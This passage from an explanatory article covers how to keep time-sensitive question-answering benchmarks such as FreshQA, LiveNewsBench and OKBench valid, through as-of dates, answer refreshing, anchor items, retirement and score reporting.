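| Always for 2016 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| For the date the question asks about | Wrong | Right | Right |

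If a question specifies 2016, the old answer key no longer penalizes an up-to-date model that follows the date. But a model that always answers as if it were still 2016 also gets the point. Both the dated question and a refreshed one are needed to distinguish the model that follows the date from this outdated model and from one that ignores the date and gives the current answer.

### Storing the history of an answer

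An evaluator can go further and store every president with a start date and an end date. If answer $a_k$ was true from $s_k$ until $e_k$, the reference answer for as-of date $t$ is

$$y(t) = a_k \quad \text{where } s_k \le t < e_k$$

The same record then supplies the correct answer for any date it covers. It also helps to explain wrong answers. "Boluarte" is wrong for January 2016 but was correct later, which suggests that the model ignored the date. "Evo Morales", a former president of Bolivia, was never correct, so the model probably didn't know the answer.

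The latest entry has no end date, which should mean only that nobody had recorded a change by the last review. Assuming the entry is still true would repeat the mistake judges made with the incomplete record in Shah and colleagues' test.

Phan and Nguyen's benchmark of Vietnamese addresses comes close to this design. Its key describes the structure in force on 1 July 2025, and "now" in its questions refers to that date. Phan and Nguyen also list what has changed since. Between April and September 2026, three provinces became centrally run cities and 22 communes became wards, all under their old names. Most questions depend only on names, so the changes made only four answers out of date. Someone who uses the benchmark today can drop or correct those four and keep the rest.

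### Refreshing the answers

FreshQA has 600 fixed questions, and its maintainers revise the answers as the world changes. FreshLLMs, the project behind it, promises updates "weekly or upon request" and keeps the older versions online. A May 2025 copy of the project's page, stored by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, lists 54 versions over 62 weeks. The longest gap between versions, from December 2024 to February 2025, was almost seven weeks.

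It is less clear whether FreshQA is still being updated. Wizwand's *SOTA Factuality-based Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code*, a page that tracks benchmark results, lists a version dated 24 November 2025. Hu and colleagues' October 2026 study used 49 FreshQA questions, none with 2026 as its reference year. This could mean that the updates had stopped or that the researchers used an older version.

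Updating a benchmark's answers doesn't fix questions whose wording is out of date. NVIDIA's *FreshQA Evaluator*, the documentation for a program that grades replies to FreshQA, gives as an example the question of which country Joe Biden has visited most "during his presidency so far". The documentation lists the answer as slow-changing, but the answer can no longer change because Biden left office in January 2025. Another example gives the age of the world's richest person as 54, which was Elon Musk's age when that dataset was made, but he turned 55 in June 2026. Anyone who keeps using one downloaded version of FreshQA therefore has a frozen benchmark, even if the maintainers release updates.

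Questions can also become easier even if their answers are kept up to date. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on the latest FreshQA without internet access. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 74.3 per cent of all questions and 46.8 per cent of the 154 classed as fast-changing. As with HotpotQA, a high score with search is therefore weak evidence that a system searches well.

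Some builders automate the refresh by storing a database query with each question. In KGQAGen, which Zhang and colleagues built after their audit, GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answer and a query in SPARQL, Wikidata's query language. A program runs the query and keeps the question if the result matches the answer. If the two don't match, a smaller model gets up to three attempts to repair the query. Of 15,451 questions, 10,787 passed, and people judged 289 of a sample of 300 correct.

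The maintainers can rerun the same queries as Wikidata changes. This finds only the changes that someone has entered in Wikidata, and any error there will carry over into the answer key. *GS-QA* (2026), a benchmark about places in the public map database OpenStreetMap, describes a fuller routine in which the maintainers update the map data, rerun the queries, repeat the original quality checks and replace any question that fails with a new one from the same template.

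*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) pairs each question with a program instead of a stored answer. On the day of the test, the program works out what a word like "tomorrow" means, opens a website and extracts the answer. The same program produced different answer keys on 31 October and 1 November. This method suits facts that change daily, but a redesigned website could break the program. Evaluators also have to save the extracted answers so that others can check the scores later.

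### Replacing the questions

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) published new questions about current events every week, instead of refreshing the answers to existing questions as FreshQA does. According to its project page, each set had about 30 questions, and submissions closed when the next set appeared. A score near 50 per cent on 30 questions has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so one week's results could not separate similar systems. The project page still describes weekly updates, but *HalluLens* (2025) notes that they continued only until December 2023.

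LiveNewsBench, a newer example, uses a model to write questions from groups of news articles about the same event. The model avoids questions whose answers may change later. The test questions come from events in the latest two months, the questions for tuning systems come from the month before, and questions about older events become training material. The first release has more than 1,100 questions and cost about 700 US dollars. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan promise a new release every quarter, with human-checked questions for at least two years.

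The new questions largely solve the memory problem. Without search, no model answered more than 21.5 per cent of them correctly, and some of those correct answers were guesses. For example, several models guessed from the CIA's history that it had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock.

Even two sets of questions from the same months can rank models differently. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan report that six models ranked in the same order on 200 human-checked questions as on the full test of 340. But the full test consists of those 200 questions and 140 others, so some of the agreement is automatic.

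| Model, with search | 200 checked questions | All 340 | The other 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 83.0% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.5% | 69.1% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5% | 65.6% | 73% |

Gemini 3 Pro is last of these four on the checked questions and second on the others. The calculation assumes that each model gave the same replies to the 200 questions in both tests. If not, variation between runs could explain part of the difference. Some of the 140 questions are probably also faulty, since the human checker rejected about 15 per cent of those that had passed the automatic checks. A change in rank between two quarterly editions could have the same causes, so it would not show that any model had improved.

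*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets anyone generate a new benchmark at any time. Its program collects the past day's news, and GPT-4.1 writes multiple-choice questions and then removes unclear ones. On 22 March 2025 this produced 2,350 questions for $4.21. Reviewers found that 92 per cent of 200 sampled questions were clear, and all the answers they checked matched the source articles.

Many OKBench questions begin with a phrase such as "As of March 22, 2025", but the date doesn't ensure that they test recent knowledge. The reviewers rejected a question with that phrase that asked how many strains of a virus a vaccine protects against, partly because a model might know the answer from older text.

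Because anyone can generate their own OKBench questions, two teams may report scores from entirely different sets. Li and colleagues therefore give each set a signature that records the model that wrote it, the model's settings, the date and time, and a random code. The program won't write the same questions twice, so the signature identifies a set but can't be used to recreate it. Users are therefore supposed to share the questions along with the signature.

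### Keeping scores comparable

Refreshing a benchmark can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. If 15 of FreshQA's 600 answers change after a model's training ends, a model without search that gives the old answers will lose 2.5 percentage points between versions. Replacing the questions can change scores much more. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) warns against "moving the goal posts" by repeatedly changing the test, and adds that many fields have no steady supply of new material.

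Under Epstein's rule for AusClinBench, a score is comparable only with scores from the same version, or from a later version that only added models. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 changed the format or scoring of 11 of the 142 questions, so their total scores are not comparable with those of version 1.0.

The other 131 or so questions suggest a way to compare versions anyway. Questions that stay the same across versions are called anchor items, and exam boards use them to put results from different years on one scale. Suppose model A took the March edition and model B the June edition. They scored $S_A$ and $S_B$ on the questions specific to each edition, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ on the anchor items. The anchors estimate the real difference between the models, so what remains is the difference between the editions:

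$$\text{how much easier June is} \approx (S_B - S_A) - (K_B - K_A)$$

Model B is probably weaker than model A if B scored 74 per cent in June and A scored 70 in March, but B got only 62 per cent of the anchors (the questions used in both months) right and A got 68. In that case, the June questions were about 10 points easier.

Such a conclusion needs many anchors. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share $d$ of $n$ anchors, the gap $K_B - K_A$ has a 95 per cent margin of error of about $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d$ at 20 per cent, the margin is about 9 points for 100 anchors and 4 points for 400. The 6-point gap in the example would therefore fall within the margin with 100 anchors, but exceed it with 400.

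Dated questions make good anchors because their answers stay correct. They should stay unpublished, since a newer model that had seen them would score too high on them and make the new edition look harder than it was. They also have to test the same skill as the other questions, so anchors about 2016 can't measure how hard it is to find this month's news. For a live search benchmark, evaluators can instead run the same few old models on every edition. Open models are best for this because a company can withdraw a model that it hosts itself.

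### When to retire a benchmark

A benchmark is no longer useful for ranking models when its outdated answers could distort scores by more than the gaps between the leading models, and nobody is going to correct those answers. It should also not be used to test search once models can answer most of its questions from memory.

A benchmark can be retired in part. LiveNewsBench moves its old test questions into the training material on a schedule. AusClinBench kept its rheumatic fever question but stopped counting the results that relied on the outdated rule text.

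Stopping a benchmark without notice can mislead people. A reader of RealTime QA's project page would think that its weekly questions were still appearing. In 2022, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues published a framework for deprecating datasets. Under it, anyone withdrawing a dataset should explain the risks, reduce the impact on users, allow appeals, give a timeline and say what happens afterwards. BetterBench, a 2024 set of 46 good practices for AI benchmarks, also includes retirement as a stage in a benchmark's life.

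Maintainers can withdraw a benchmark from use without deleting it. If they keep the questions, the answer key and the dates, other researchers can still check old results. Checking is harder for work based on the World Factbook now that the CIA has removed its archive.

### What to report with a score

Readers can interpret a score on time-sensitive questions only if they know the dates behind it. Evaluators should publish:

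- the benchmark's version or signature and its snapshot date, with a saved copy of the questions and key
- the day of the test, any date that the prompt or software gave the model, and the as-of date of the questions
- the model's version and stated cutoff, and its scores both with and without search if it can search
- the judge's version, and whether its instructions were to follow the key
- the share of questions that are time-sensitive, the share known to have expired, and the date of the last check
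- separate scores for questions that have stayed the same since the previous version and for those that have changed
- the model's full replies, so that others can regrade them if the key turns out to be wrong

Maintainers should add the date of their last update and say when they expect the next one, or state that there won't be one.
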